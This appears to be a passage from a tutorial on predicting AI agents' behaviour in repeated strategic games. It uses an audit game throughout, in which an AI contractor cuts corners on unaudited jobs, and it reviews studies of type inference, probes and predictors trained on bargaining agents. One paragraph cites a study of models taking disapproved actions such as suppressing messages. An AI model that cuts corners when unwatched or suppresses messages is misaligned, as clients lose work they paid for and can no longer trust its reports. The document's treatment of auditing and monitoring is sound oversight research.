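Because a reactive contractor responds to what the client does, the client shouldn't decide each job in isolation. Applying the one-third rule job by job would make the client alternate between trusting and auditing, which earns 2.85 points per job against a reactive contractor. Auditing every job earns 2.9, because the contractor then rarely cuts corners. Averaged over all three types, weighted by their current probabilities, the figures are 2.73 and 2.82. Albrecht and colleagues use an algorithm that lays out the possible futures as a tree,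 weights each branch by the current beliefs and the types' predictions, and picks the action with the highest expected total. The tree grows exponentially with the number of jobs, so in practice programs search only a few jobs ahead or sample some of the branches.

They also prove that the forecasts eventually become accurate if the counterpart keeps one type throughout, that type is on the list, and every type on the list has a prior above zero. This result extends a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, which requires a form of what game theorists call a grain of truth.

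### Types that model the forecaster

A reactive contractor follows a fixed habit, but a type can also describe a contractor who holds beliefs about the client and revises them. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) develops the general version of this idea, the interactive POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes one decision-maker who cannot see the state of the world directly and acts on a probability distribution over it. In the interactive version, the distribution also covers the other agents' abilities, preferences and beliefs, which can include beliefs about the decision-maker and about what she believes. If there are no other agents, the model reduces to an ordinary POMDP.

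In the audit game, a simple type of this kind would be a contractor with g = 5 that estimates the client's audit rate from experience. Suppose its estimate is (audits + 1)/(jobs + 2) and it makes a logit response with precision 1. Before the three recorded jobs, its estimates would have been 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5, so it would have cut corners with probability 0.79, 0.62 and 0.73. The joint probability of the observed choices is therefore 0.22 under this type, compared with 0.73 under the reactive type and 0.125 under the erratic one. The client could add this type to the list and update its probability in the same way as the others. Its predictions change more slowly than those of the reactive type. Auditing the third job instead of trusting would lower the predicted probability of cutting corners on the fourth only from 0.79 to 0.62.

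Each additional level of beliefs about beliefs adds computation. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) approximates the nested beliefs with random samples, drawn and updated separately at each level. This makes beliefs easier to track but doesn't reduce the number of plans the forecaster has to compare. For most practical forecasts, the data can probably support only a short list of types with at most one level of modelling.

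### When the true type is missing

Suppose the contractor's control code hits a time limit on 70% of jobs, whatever the client does. No type on the list behaves like this. If the client audits every other job, the probability of the erratic type will approach 1 because its rate of 50% is the closest available, and the forecast will stay near 0.5. This growing confidence is misleading because Bayes' rule only compares the listed types with one another, and the best of them can still be wrong.

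The client has to compare a type's expected behaviour with the record to find out whether the type fits. Over 40 jobs, an agent of the erratic type would cut corners about 20 times on average, and the probability of 28 or more cases is only 0.8%. A client that counts 28 should therefore doubt the type, however high its posterior probability.

A contractor's total can also match a type that does not describe its behaviour. A contractor that strictly alternated between complying and cutting corners would match the erratic type's total exactly, but an erratic contractor would produce such a pattern over 20 jobs only about twice in a million. Albrecht and colleagues therefore built a test that combines several statistics and learns the distribution of the combined score during the interaction. In their experiments, the test was accurate and needed little computing power.

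The client can prepare for a missing type by including one that learns. Albrecht and Stone point out that a type may contain a learning method. For example, a catch-all type might start by treating every rate of corner-cutting as equally likely, then predict a cut on the next job with probability (cuts + 1)/(jobs + 2). After 28 cuts in 40 jobs, that probability is 0.69. If the catch-all type's prior were a third of the erratic type's, its posterior probability would now be 0.62, and the overall forecast of a cut would also be 0.62.

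The list of types doesn't have to be perfect. In one grid-world pursuit game that Albrecht and Stone describe, an agent did well without knowing the other agents' true types, as long as it knew types that were similar enough. Here, too, the client audits whether the forecast is 0.5 or 0.7. But the game was simple, and similarity is harder to judge for an agent with a hidden prompt.

### When the types look alike

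Suppose company policy has so far required an audit of every job, and the client thinks the contractor is equally likely to be careful or reactive. On audited jobs, a careful contractor cuts corners 5% of the time and a reactive one 10% of the time, so it would typically take more than 100 jobs for the odds between them to change by a factor of ten. The client can recognise this problem when the probabilities assigned to the two types barely change even though the forecasts are accurate. Those forecasts are accurate only under the current policy. If the client stopped auditing, a careful contractor would still cut corners 5% of the time, but a reactive one would do so 90% of the time.

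The client can tell the types apart by leaving one job unaudited and auditing the next. If the contractor cuts corners on the audited job, the odds that it is the reactive type rise by a factor of 18. This plan earns an average of 6.2 points over the two jobs, compared with 5.85 for auditing both, so the experiment is worthwhile in this case.

Other experiments can do lasting damage. An example from Albrecht and colleagues translates easily into the audit game. The contractor does honest work as long as the client trusts it, but each audit may provoke it into cutting corners on every later job, with a probability of 10% for one type and 50% for the other. A client that always trusts the contractor earns 4 points per job and never learns which type it has.

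The client would lose 1 point on that job by auditing it. If the audit provoked the contractor, the client would earn 2 points instead of 4 on every later job. With both types equally likely and ten jobs left, the expected loss is 7 points. The information would also be useless, since the client should trust the contractor in both cases. The client still wouldn't be certain of the type, because both types sometimes retaliate.

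Albrecht and Stone warn that a client experimenting at random ignores the risk of influencing the counterpart in unintended ways. They prefer estimating the value of information, which is how much the client would gain from making better decisions afterwards. The tree calculation includes this value automatically, because each branch contains the beliefs the client would then hold. But a tree that extends only two jobs ahead omits later benefits, and one built on the wrong types gives a wrong estimate of what an experiment would reveal.

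### When the counterpart changes type

An AI agent's behaviour can change abruptly when its supplier replaces the model or rewrites the prompt. Suppose the client trusts a careful contractor on 30 jobs, and it complies on all of them. The supplier then installs a new model that behaves like the reactive type and cuts corners on every job that follows. With the original three types and priors, the client's forecast probability of corner-cutting would rise above 1/3 only after the ninth of these jobs. By then the client would have lost 18 points compared with auditing all nine.

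Types that never vary their behaviour make the problem worse. In another example from Albrecht and colleagues, one type always chooses action A, the other always chooses B, and the counterpart switches between them at random. Once it has taken both actions, both types have probability zero and Bayes' rule no longer gives an answer. Each type should therefore assign a positive probability to every action the counterpart can take.

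They also study a version of the update that adds the probabilities a type gave to the observed actions instead of multiplying them. It can learn how often a counterpart uses each type, but they prove this only for deterministic types that never choose the same action as one another. In the audit game, it would learn very little from the three jobs above, giving the careful, erratic and reactive types probabilities of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.36.

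Forgetting old data works better here. The client can take the probability each type gave to a past choice and raise it to a power that shrinks with the choice's age, such as 1 for the latest job, 0.8 for the one before and 0.64 for the one before that. Following the supplier's change, the forecast would be 0.19 after one case of corner-cutting and 0.43 after two, so the client would begin auditing seven jobs earlier. While the contractor was still careful, the forecast would have been 0.06 instead of 0.05. The main drawback is that a single lapse by a careful contractor also raises the forecast to 0.19.

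The client can also model the switching directly. If it assumes a 2% chance before each job that the contractor's type is redrawn from the priors, the forecast is 0.16 after one case and 0.54 after two. After two cases the reactive type is already the most likely, whereas with forgetting it is still far behind the erratic type. The client needs a rough estimate of how often such changes occur, which the supplier's release history may provide.

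Fit tests can help tell whether the counterpart has switched types or its type is missing from the set. If its type is missing, the known types predict badly from the start, whereas after a switch, a type that used to predict well suddenly fails. The client should therefore test fit on the most recent jobs separately, as well as on the whole record.

### Can a language model do the inference?

The client could also give the record to a language model and ask what the contractor will do next. If the contractor is also a language model, types with beliefs about the client are realistic only if the contractor can model the client.

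Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested this with repeated games of hide-and-seek. Both players choose one of two actions. The seeker wins a point if they match, and the hider wins if they differ. The opponents were programs with known rules, including some that estimated the other player's next move and updated the estimate by Bayesian methods. The researchers therefore knew the opponent's belief and the exact probability of each action, and could score a language model's estimates of both.

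GPT-5.4, one of the stronger models in the betting games discussed earlier, was poor at working out what its opponents believed. In 24 matches, it saw only the history of play and had to estimate the probability that the opponent gave to each of its possible moves. Its mean squared error was 0.027, while answering 0.5 every time would have given 0.013. Asking for this estimate also didn't reliably improve its forecast of the opponent's next action. The error was 0.064 without the estimate and 0.059 with it, a difference within the margin of error.

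GPT-5.4 used the opponent's belief well when the researchers supplied it. On 54 decisions from six other matches, they gave the model either its own earlier estimate or the opponent's true belief. The true belief reduced the forecast error from 0.043 to 0.015, which corresponds to a drop in typical error from about 21 to 12 percentage points. It also raised the share of decisions in which the model chose the better action from 66.7% to 96.3%. In another test, GPT-5.4 received the opponent's exact updating rules and carried its own calculations forward from round to round. Its forecasts were within 0.001 of the true probability in 52 of 54 cases.

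The histories contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted. A predictor that Xie and colleagues trained on separate matches had an error of only 0.019 on the same histories, although GPT-5.4 lacked that training.

Training also helped Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model, but mainly when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings. With that description, training on the true action probabilities reduced its error from 0.081 to 0.010, while a constant forecast had an error of 0.059. On a fresh set of matches, removing the description raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training with the description omitted from half of the examples cut the error on prompts without it by about a third, but made predictions worse for the simplest of the belief-based opponents.

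A consistent explanation from a language model is weak evidence that its forecast is accurate. After one round of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B's stated prediction, best reply and final action agreed more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts had an error of 0.117, compared with 0.078 for a constant forecast. The tests cover only one two-action game, and Xie and colleagues note that a simple rule of thumb could turn a supplied belief into a good choice.

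In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple linear classifiers, known as probes, on the internal activity of three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The probes estimated facts about the game from a model's activity just before it chose an action. In four of five tasks, such as estimating an opponent's strategy or hidden card, the probes' estimates were more accurate than the models' own statements.

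One of their experiments closely resembles the choice between a careful and a reactive contractor. They told the model in its prompt that its opponent was one of two types. When each type kept to a single strategy in every round, the probes identified the right type more than 75% of the time in the larger models. When each type had different strategies for rounds labelled blue and red, accuracy fell below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The reactive contractor likewise has one rate after an audit and another after an unaudited job.

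The models also became worse at updating over time. Sobotka and colleagues measured how closely the changes in a model's beliefs followed Bayes' rule. For example, a cut after an unaudited job should multiply the odds of the reactive type against the erratic type by 1.8. The correlation between the decoded and correct updates fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round, and the models increasingly underreacted to new evidence. The probes recovered the opponent's first and latest moves most easily and the middle ones least easily.

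Better inference alone might not improve these models' play. In about 95% of the repeated games, they would have earned more by best responding to their own decoded beliefs than they did with their actual choices. Even a forecaster who knew such a counterpart's beliefs exactly should therefore allow for errors in its choices, as logit response does. Stating the decoded beliefs in the prompt changed the models' actions but did not consistently raise their payoffs. GPT-5.4 did improve, but it received the true beliefs and is a more capable model, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

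### Adding structure or simulation

In *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model predicts an opponent's actions using a diagram of how the opponent makes decisions. The diagram starts with direct links from what the opponent can observe to its action. After each round, the language model suggests intermediate steps, such as a belief the opponent may have formed, and the program keeps those that recur most often. To make a prediction, the model works through the diagram one step at a time, using examples of earlier reasoning about the same opponent that led to correct predictions.

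Cao and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o, an older model, in a beauty contest where the target was 80% of the average. Adding the parts of the method one at a time gave these results:

| Version | Prediction deviation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With direct links only | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With pruning of the diagram | 26.9% | 0.54 |
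| With stored examples | 25.3% | 0.61 |

About 70% of the improvement in prediction came from the direct links, which only make the model consider how each observation might affect the opponent. The method may therefore help more by giving the model a checklist than by discovering how the opponent thinks. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the links are inferred dependencies that have not been verified as causes. A stored example may also contain bad reasoning that happened to lead to a correct prediction.

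Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, studied repeated negotiations between a buyer and a seller, and between two agents trading resources. They first had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate 20 times under each of 49 pairs of prompts. Reading the history was often not enough to change the results, which were usually about the same in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

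The method uses a second language model to imitate the opponent, based on past negotiations. Before each move, the agent proposes five strategies, simulates the rest of the negotiation under each one against the imitation, and makes the move with the best simulated result. With Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, this gave the highest average improvement in 11 of 12 combinations of model and role. Some of the leads were far smaller than the margin of error, such as 2.80 against 2.78 for Claude as the seller. Asking a single model to do all the simulation in its own reasoning usually worked less well.

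Liu and colleagues also prove that, with payoffs from 0 to 1, errors in the imitation can distort the estimated value of a plan by at most the sum of the errors in the probabilities of the opponent's remaining moves. This guarantee is weak for long negotiations, since errors of 0.1 on each of five moves could distort the estimate by 0.5.

A client shouldn't use this imitation directly as a forecast. Its prompt includes an instruction to favour the agent's own side when the opponent's response is uncertain. This encourages the agent to try new strategies, but it would make the client underestimate corner-cutting. The imitation also represents the opponent's average past behaviour, so it would be slow to reflect a change in the opponent's model or prompt.

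Neither paper compared its method with explicit Bayesian updating over a list of types. For a contractor with two possible actions, the update takes a few lines of code. GPT-5.4's results suggest that a language model does better when it doesn't have to infer the counterpart's beliefs itself. A client could therefore ask a language model to suggest types from the contract, the supplier's documentation and the record, and compute the probabilities with ordinary code.

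## Training a predictor on games played by other AI agents

The predictor that Xie and colleagues trained on separate matches had an advantage over GPT-5.4 because it had already seen how such opponents tend to play. A client with records of many AI contractors has a similar advantage, even if it knows almost nothing about the one it has just hired. A statistical model can learn from the records when contractors tend to cut corners, then adjust to the new contractor after a few jobs. The client doesn't need to write down types or estimate payoffs. ToMnet, a neural network from 2018, similarly learned to predict artificial agents from recordings of their behaviour.

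### Weighing the population against the newcomer

Suppose the client's records cover many contractors, whose rates of corner-cutting average μ with a standard deviation of σ. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, and a new contractor has cut corners on c of its first n jobs, then

forecast = (m × μ + c)/(m + n), where m = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1

The population data therefore carry the same weight as m extra observed jobs. With an average rate of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.133, m is about 8. A new contractor that has cut corners on four of six jobs gets a forecast of 0.40, so the client should audit. If the standard deviation is only 0.05, m is 63 and the forecast is 0.24, so the client should trust the contractor. When contractors are nearly all alike, four bad jobs out of six are more likely to be bad luck. The catch-all type in the previous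 section used the same formula with an average of 0.5 and an m of 2.

The formula treats all jobs alike, but a contractor may be careful with large jobs and careless with small ones. Similarly, a bargaining agent may refuse a 30% share in the first round and accept it in the tenth. To handle dozens of such circumstances, a predictor has to learn from examples how much to rely on the population in each situation.

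### The games and the agents

*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested such a predictor on AI agents that were not in its training data. The agents played bargaining and negotiation games from *GLEE* (2024), a framework for two-player economic games in natural language. The GLEE dataset contains 587,000 decisions by 13 language models in more than 80,000 games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion.

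In the bargaining game, two agents divide a sum of money. One proposes a split and sends a message, and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection they swap roles. Each agent discounts later agreements by a factor δ per round, so a share agreed in round r is worth δ^(r−1) times its value in round 1. In the negotiation game, a seller and a buyer alternate price offers for one item. Each has a valuation, which the other may not know, and the agent receiving an offer can also leave for an outside option. The predictor forecasts whether an agent will accept the current offer and how large its next offer will be.

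The predictor learned general patterns from the 13 language models, which formed the source population. They all had the same instructions, so they differed only in the underlying model. Together they provided about 62,000 games and 197,000 decisions to accept or reject.

The 91 target agents came from a student hackathon in December 2025, in which 34 teams competed for $2,000. Shapira and colleagues counted each version that a team submitted as a separate agent. All the teams had to use Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, so their agents differed in scaffolding. The predictor therefore had to forecast agents that differed in scaffolding after training on agents that differed in another way.

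Equilibrium theory also gives forecasts for some of these games. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, both sides know the discount factors and there is no limit on rounds. The first proposer keeps a share of (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ is the other side's, and the other side accepts at once. One hackathon configuration had $1 million to divide, full information, no round limit and a discount factor of 0.9 for both agents. In equilibrium, the first proposer would offer the other agent about $474,000, and the other agent would accept.

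The hackathon's bargaining games lasted six rounds on average. At a discount factor of 0.9, a deal in the sixth round is worth 59% of the same deal in the first. Such delay can still be part of an equilibrium when agents have private information, and half of the bargaining configurations hid the other side's discount factor. Shapira and colleagues did not use an equilibrium forecast as a baseline, so the study does not show how well one would have done.

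### Turning a decision into a table row

The predictor uses a table with one row per decision. This invented row describes an agent that must respond to an offer in the bargaining game.

| Part of the row | Contents |
|---|---|
| Game | round 3 of 12; $10,000 to divide; both discount factors 0.8 |
| Current offer | 40% for the agent |
| History | 35% offered and rejected in round 1; 45% offered and rejected in round 2 |
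| Messages | five numbers summarising the text |
| Observer | numbers taken from a small language model |
| Identity marker | which agent is deciding |
| Label | rejected |

The game columns cover up to five earlier rounds and leave out any value private to either player. A standard program turns the text of the current round's messages into 384 numbers, which a second step compresses to five.

The observer is a language model with one to two billion parameters, far smaller than the agents it helps to predict. Shapira and colleagues give it the public state of the game and the dialogue, in a prompt that ends just before the decision to accept or reject. They discard its answer and keep its hidden state, the numbers that the network computes internally before it produces a word. They freeze the observer's weights, so it is not trained for this task, and they do not give it the target's earlier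 games.

The probes in the previous section also used a model's internal activity, but they needed access to the player itself. The observer is a separate model that reads only the transcript, so a client could use one even if the contractor's supplier disclosed nothing.

The identity marker has one column for each source agent and one for the target, with a 1 in the column of the agent that made the decision. The hackathon data contain about three accept-or-reject decisions per bargaining game, so 16 observed games supply at most about 48 rows on average, compared with up to 3,000 from the source agents. Without the marker, the predictor could not distinguish the target's rows from the others and would be unlikely to give them extra weight.

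The last component is TabPFN, a model already trained to make predictions from tables in general. It receives the labelled rows and a new unlabelled one, and predicts the missing label without retraining. Changing the target therefore requires only new rows. Each test run took 10 to 30 seconds on a single graphics processor.

### Predicting acceptance

Shapira and colleagues scored the forecasts of acceptance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If one picks an accepted offer and a rejected one at random, the AUC is the probability that the predictor gave the accepted offer the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They calculated it separately for each target and averaged the results. With 16 observed games, the figures were:

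| Method | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Table with the best observer | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Table without an observer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The last method gave Gemini the current game and the target's earlier games and asked it to predict the target's next decision. This method was at a disadvantage because a prompt cannot easily hold thousands of rows of data about other agents.

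The observed games helped the predictor much more in bargaining than in negotiation. Without them, the best version scored 0.67 in bargaining, and one version scored 0.81 in negotiation. The 16 games added 16 points in bargaining but only about four in negotiation, where the predictor learned most of what it could from the population. Direct prompting without any examples did no better than guessing in negotiation.

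These AUCs translate into points in the audit game. Suppose contractors cut corners on a third of jobs, the rate at which a client with no further information is indifferent between its two actions. Suppose also that the predictor's scores for honest and dishonest jobs follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the client can convert each score into a correct probability. At an AUC of 0.83, the client would audit 75% of the dishonest jobs and 25% of the honest ones. It would earn 3.00 points per job, halfway between the 2.67 it earns without a predictor and the 3.33 it would earn with perfect foresight. It would earn 2.95 at an AUC of 0.79 and 2.93 at 0.77. A predictor of this quality therefore adds about 0.3 points per job, and the observer adds about 0.05.

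A high AUC doesn't show that a predictor's probabilities are correct, because AUC measures only how well the predictor ranks cases. A predictor that gave every dishonest job a 0.30 probability of dishonesty and every honest job 0.10 would have an AUC of 1. But a client that audited only when the probability was above one-third would trust every contractor and earn nothing on the dishonest jobs. Before using such a predictor, the client should check, for example, that about 30% of jobs with a forecast of 0.3 are dishonest.

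### Which parts of the table matter

Shapira and colleagues removed one part of the row at a time, using the Gemma observer and 16 observed games.

| Version | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete row | 0.831 | 0.826 |
| Without message summary | 0.833 | 0.815 |
| Without observer | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Without identity marker | 0.779 | 0.817 |
| Without game columns | 0.778 | 0.615 |

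The game columns were essential in negotiation, where whether a price is acceptable depends on how it compares with the valuations. The identity marker added five points in bargaining and one in negotiation, which fits the finding that the target's own games mattered more in bargaining. Once the table included the observer, the message summary added nothing in bargaining and very little in negotiation.

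The observer's discarded answer, its stated probability of acceptance, predicted poorly on its own. Its AUC was 0.55 in bargaining and 0.40 in negotiation, where guessing would have done better. The same model's hidden state improved the forecasts in both games. *Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025) also has a language model watch a game from outside, but it scores the strategies the model names, and that kind of output predicted poorly here.

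The headline comparison may overstate the gain in negotiation. In a separate test, a predictor trained on only the game columns scored 0.827, higher than the 0.803 of the supposedly richer baseline. Adding the Gemma observer to the game columns raised the score by about one point, to 0.838, while adding the Qwen observer raised it to 0.863. In bargaining, the Gemma observer still added nearly four points.

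The published standard errors, about 0.01 in most cases, are probably also too small, because they were calculated as if the five random repetitions for each agent were independent observations and successive versions from the same team were unrelated agents.

The comparison with direct prompting is also limited because Gemini had to answer without writing out any reasoning. In a pilot with five targets per game, Shapira and colleagues let it reason first. Gemini then matched the table in bargaining after eight observed games, at 0.86, and beat it in negotiation with no observed games, by 0.70 to 0.62. With 16 observed games, the table led by 7 points in bargaining and 11 in negotiation. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also well behind the best current models, so a newer model might narrow the gap further, though the result for GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek suggests that a newer model alone may not close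 it.

### Predicting the next offer

For the size of the next offer, Shapira and colleagues used R², which compares the squared errors of a forecast with those of always predicting the average. A value of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means no better than the average, and a negative value means worse. These are the median scores with 16 observed games:

| Method | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
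| Table with observer | 0.67 to 0.68 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| Table without observer | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | −0.3 | 0.51 |

In bargaining, the Gemma observer reduced the typical error on a $10,000 split from $552 to $473. In negotiation, it did not improve predictions, because earlier prices and the target's observed games already predicted the next price well. A client negotiating a price could use a table of past offers instead of the language model.

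Direct prompting worked poorly for this task. In bargaining, Gemini's predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average offer, even after it had read 16 of the target's games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that producing a number one token at a time is a bad way to make calibrated numerical estimates.

They report medians because for some agents the predictor made extreme errors in a small number of configurations, and those errors would have dominated an average. A forecaster facing a single counterpart cannot know beforehand whether it is one of those agents, but she can distrust any forecast that falls far outside the range of offers it has made so far.

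### Learning a model of play in rock-paper-scissors

TabPFN forecasts an agent's decision without explaining in readable form how the agent makes it. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) looked for predictors that a person can read. They used repeated rock-paper-scissors, where a win scored 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

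Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 programmed bots. Seven bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat their own previous move. The other eight used patterns in the player's moves to predict the next one and played to beat it. Wang and colleagues took 129,087 choices by 411 people from an earlier experiment and collected 90,000 choices from each of four language models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B.

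They compared four ways to forecast the player's next move from the rounds so far.

- Nash equilibrium gives each move a probability of 1/3 in every round.
- A behavioural learning model keeps a score for each move in each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds. It raises the score of a move that paid off or would have paid off, and also forecasts what the opponent will do.
- A recurrent neural network processes the rounds in order and carries information forward in an internal memory.
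- AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, uses a language model to write and revise short Python programs. It keeps those that predict well and are simple.

AlphaEvolve started from a program equivalent to the Nash forecast. Gemini 2.5 Flash then proposed changes, and the system fitted up to ten numerical parameters in each new program to half of the games. Wang and colleagues tested the resulting programs on the other half by cross-validation, refitting the parameters on one part of those games and scoring the forecasts on the rest.

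The score was normalised likelihood, the geometric mean of the probabilities the forecaster gave to the player's actual moves. The equilibrium forecast always scores 1/3. A simple program that AlphaEvolve found for predicting Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491. Over a 300-round game, that difference makes the player's moves about 10^50 times as likely under the program as under equilibrium, even though the program was far from certain about any single move.

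All three learned methods predicted the choices of people and of every language model more accurately than equilibrium did. The programs also beat the behavioural learning model in all five datasets. They did about as well as the neural network for people and GPT OSS 120B, and better for the other three models, perhaps because the network overfitted. Wang and colleagues reported the best of three attempts for each method, so all the scores are slightly optimistic.

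The equilibrium forecast lost partly because the experiment used only bots that a player can exploit. Against a bot with a fixed rule, a player does best by learning the rule and playing the move that beats it, which makes the player very predictable. An opponent that played randomly would have given the language models nothing to learn, and the equilibrium forecast might then have been harder to beat. The result applies to counterparts whose opponents have habits, such as a contractor whose client audits on a regular schedule.

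### What the programs contain

For each player, Wang and colleagues then examined the simplest program whose likelihood was within 0.005 of the best. Every one of these programs kept a running value for each move based on past rewards and used a record of the opponent's moves to forecast the next one.

The programs differed mainly in the size of that record. The programs for people and GPT OSS 120B tracked only how often the opponent had played each move. Those for the two Gemini models tracked how often each move followed each previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 tracked what followed each pair of moves. These differences match the players' results. GPT-5.1 and the Gemini models won more often than people did and found the bots' patterns sooner, while GPT OSS 120B won less often as the game went on.

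None of the programs assumed that the opponent was modelling the player in return. In cognitive hierarchy terms, they all describe level-1 players. That may explain why even the strongest models did only slightly better than random play against the two hardest adaptive bots.

The size of the record would also matter in the audit game. Suppose the client repeats a schedule of audit, audit, trust, and the contractor has g = 5 and best-responds to the pattern it has noticed. The table shows what the contractor does after seeing the schedule many times.

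| What the contractor tracks | When it cuts corners | Client's payoff per job |
|---|---|---|
| The overall audit rate | never | 3.33 |
| What follows each kind of job | second audit and trusted job | 1.67 |
| What follows each pair of jobs | trusted job only | 2.00 |

A contractor that tracks only the overall rate expects an audit with probability 2/3, so it complies. One that remembers the previous job knows that an audit follows an audit half the time, so it cuts corners after every audit. One that remembers two jobs predicts the schedule perfectly. If the client instead audited each job at random with probability 2/3, all three contractors would comply and the client would earn 3.33. A client that doesn't know how much the contractor remembers should therefore avoid regular schedules.

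### From one agent to another

Wang and colleagues tested how similar the players were by refitting the parameters of one player's program to another player's games and measuring how well it predicted those games. Among the Gemini models and GPT-5.1, a program found for one model predicted the others well. The losses compared with the best program were 0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.005 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.017 for GPT-5.1, which are small beside the 0.158 gain over equilibrium for Flash. The program for people predicted the language models significantly worse than the models' own programs did, and the reverse was also true. A client that forecasts an AI contractor from studies of human contractors may therefore start with the wrong kind of predictive model.

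In this test, the structure of a program transferred to a new player, but the program still had to be refit to that player's choices. Each refit used about 75 games of 300 rounds, or 22,500 choices, whereas the bargaining predictor adapted with a few dozen. A client will not have thousands of observations of a new contractor before having to decide.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes ROTE, a method that starts from much shorter records. ROTE writes several Python programs that could explain an agent's actions so far, gives more weight to those that fit, and predicts the next action from the weighted set. In one illustration, it settles on a script for a robot's movements after seven steps. For a contractor, such a script might be "cut corners unless the last job was audited". The method resembles updating over a list of types, except that a program writes the list.

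A program can predict an agent's choices well without describing how the agent decides, and Wang and colleagues present their programs only as hypotheses. This matters when the client changes the incentives. When the researchers multiplied all the payoffs by ten, the likelihood for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only from 0.491 to 0.462, but that change leaves every best response the same. The client would want to know what happens if g rises from 5 to 8 while the other payoffs stay fixed, and two programs with equal scores on past games could make different predictions for that case.

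### Finding a relevant population

The bargaining study shows that a predictor trained on older models can carry over to newer agents with unfamiliar scaffolding. Its source models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2. However, all the targets used two closely related Gemini models, which are also old now. The study did not test targets with both unfamiliar scaffolding and varied underlying models, which a client's contractors would probably have.

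The source games also had the same rules and the same kinds of decision as the target games. A client could not use records of these bargaining games to predict whether a contractor will cut corners, because bargaining involves nothing like an audit. The client would need records of contractors on similar jobs, including what the client did each time and whether the work was good. A platform that handles many such contracts might have these records, but a single client usually would not.

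Even a suitable population can be misleading about how much new agents differ. The source agents in the bargaining study, for example, all had the same instructions. If the population is more uniform than the new agents, m in the simple formula above will be too large, and the client will adjust too slowly to an unusual contractor. The client can reduce this risk by leaving some suppliers out of the training data, testing the predictor on their contractors, and choosing the m that gives the best forecasts.

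Acting on the forecasts can also change what there is to predict. Shapira and colleagues tested their predictor on recorded games and did not have an agent use it to choose offers. A negotiator that makes the lowest offer the predictor expects the other side to accept will tend to pick offers where the predictor is too optimistic. The client has the same problem if it stops auditing whenever the forecast is low, because a contractor that notices may start to cut corners on those jobs. The client should keep auditing a few of them at random to deter the contractor and collect new rows for the table.

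## Sampling the counterpart's behaviour in advance

If the supplier allows it, a client can collect more data on its contractor without waiting for real jobs. It can give the contractor a trial job, note whether it cuts corners, and repeat the trial as often as it likes with fresh copies, which, unlike a human contractor, don't remember the earlier trials. Trials also avoid the risk of provoking the contractor by auditing a real job.

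### What the client can run

| What the client has | What it can estimate | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The complete agent | How often the agent cuts corners in the situation the trial presents | Whether the real job will look the same to the agent |
| The base model without its scaffolding | How the model's choices change with payoffs and instructions | What the supplier's prompt, filters and control code add |
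| A similar model | A rough starting forecast | The size of most effects, and sometimes their direction |
| Logs of past jobs | How the agent behaved on real work | How it would respond to conditions that never occurred |

The gap between the first two rows can be large. Hadfield and Koh note that hidden prompts and filters can change a model's output before it reaches the user. Scaffolding probably accounted for most of the differences between the 91 hackathon agents in the bargaining study.

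A similar model is an even weaker substitute. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, measured how often 23 language models took actions that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message. When the researchers added irrelevant material to the scenario, Anthropic's models misbehaved more often, Meta's misbehaved less often and Google's hardly changed. A client that tested models from a different family than the counterpart's could therefore get even the direction of an effect wrong.

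### How many runs

Suppose the client has the complete agent and it cuts corners in 30 of 100 trials. If r is the observed rate and n the number of independent runs, the 95% interval is approximately

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

which here gives 0.21 to 0.39. That range includes the client's threshold of 1/3, so 100 runs don't settle the matter. If the observed rate stayed at 0.30, the interval would exclude 1/3 only after about 730 runs. Because the observed rate also varies by chance, the client would need about 1,500 runs to have an 80% chance of such a result when the true rate is 0.30. An observed rate of 0.50 would need only about 35.

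But the extra runs may not be worth doing. If the true rate is 0.30, trusting earns 2.8 points per job and auditing earns 2.7, so a wrong decision loses only 0.1 points per job. If the client had no opinion about the rate before the 100 trials, learning the exact rate afterwards would add only about 0.02 points per job on average. More runs would be worthwhile only if they took very few resources or the client had many jobs to assign.

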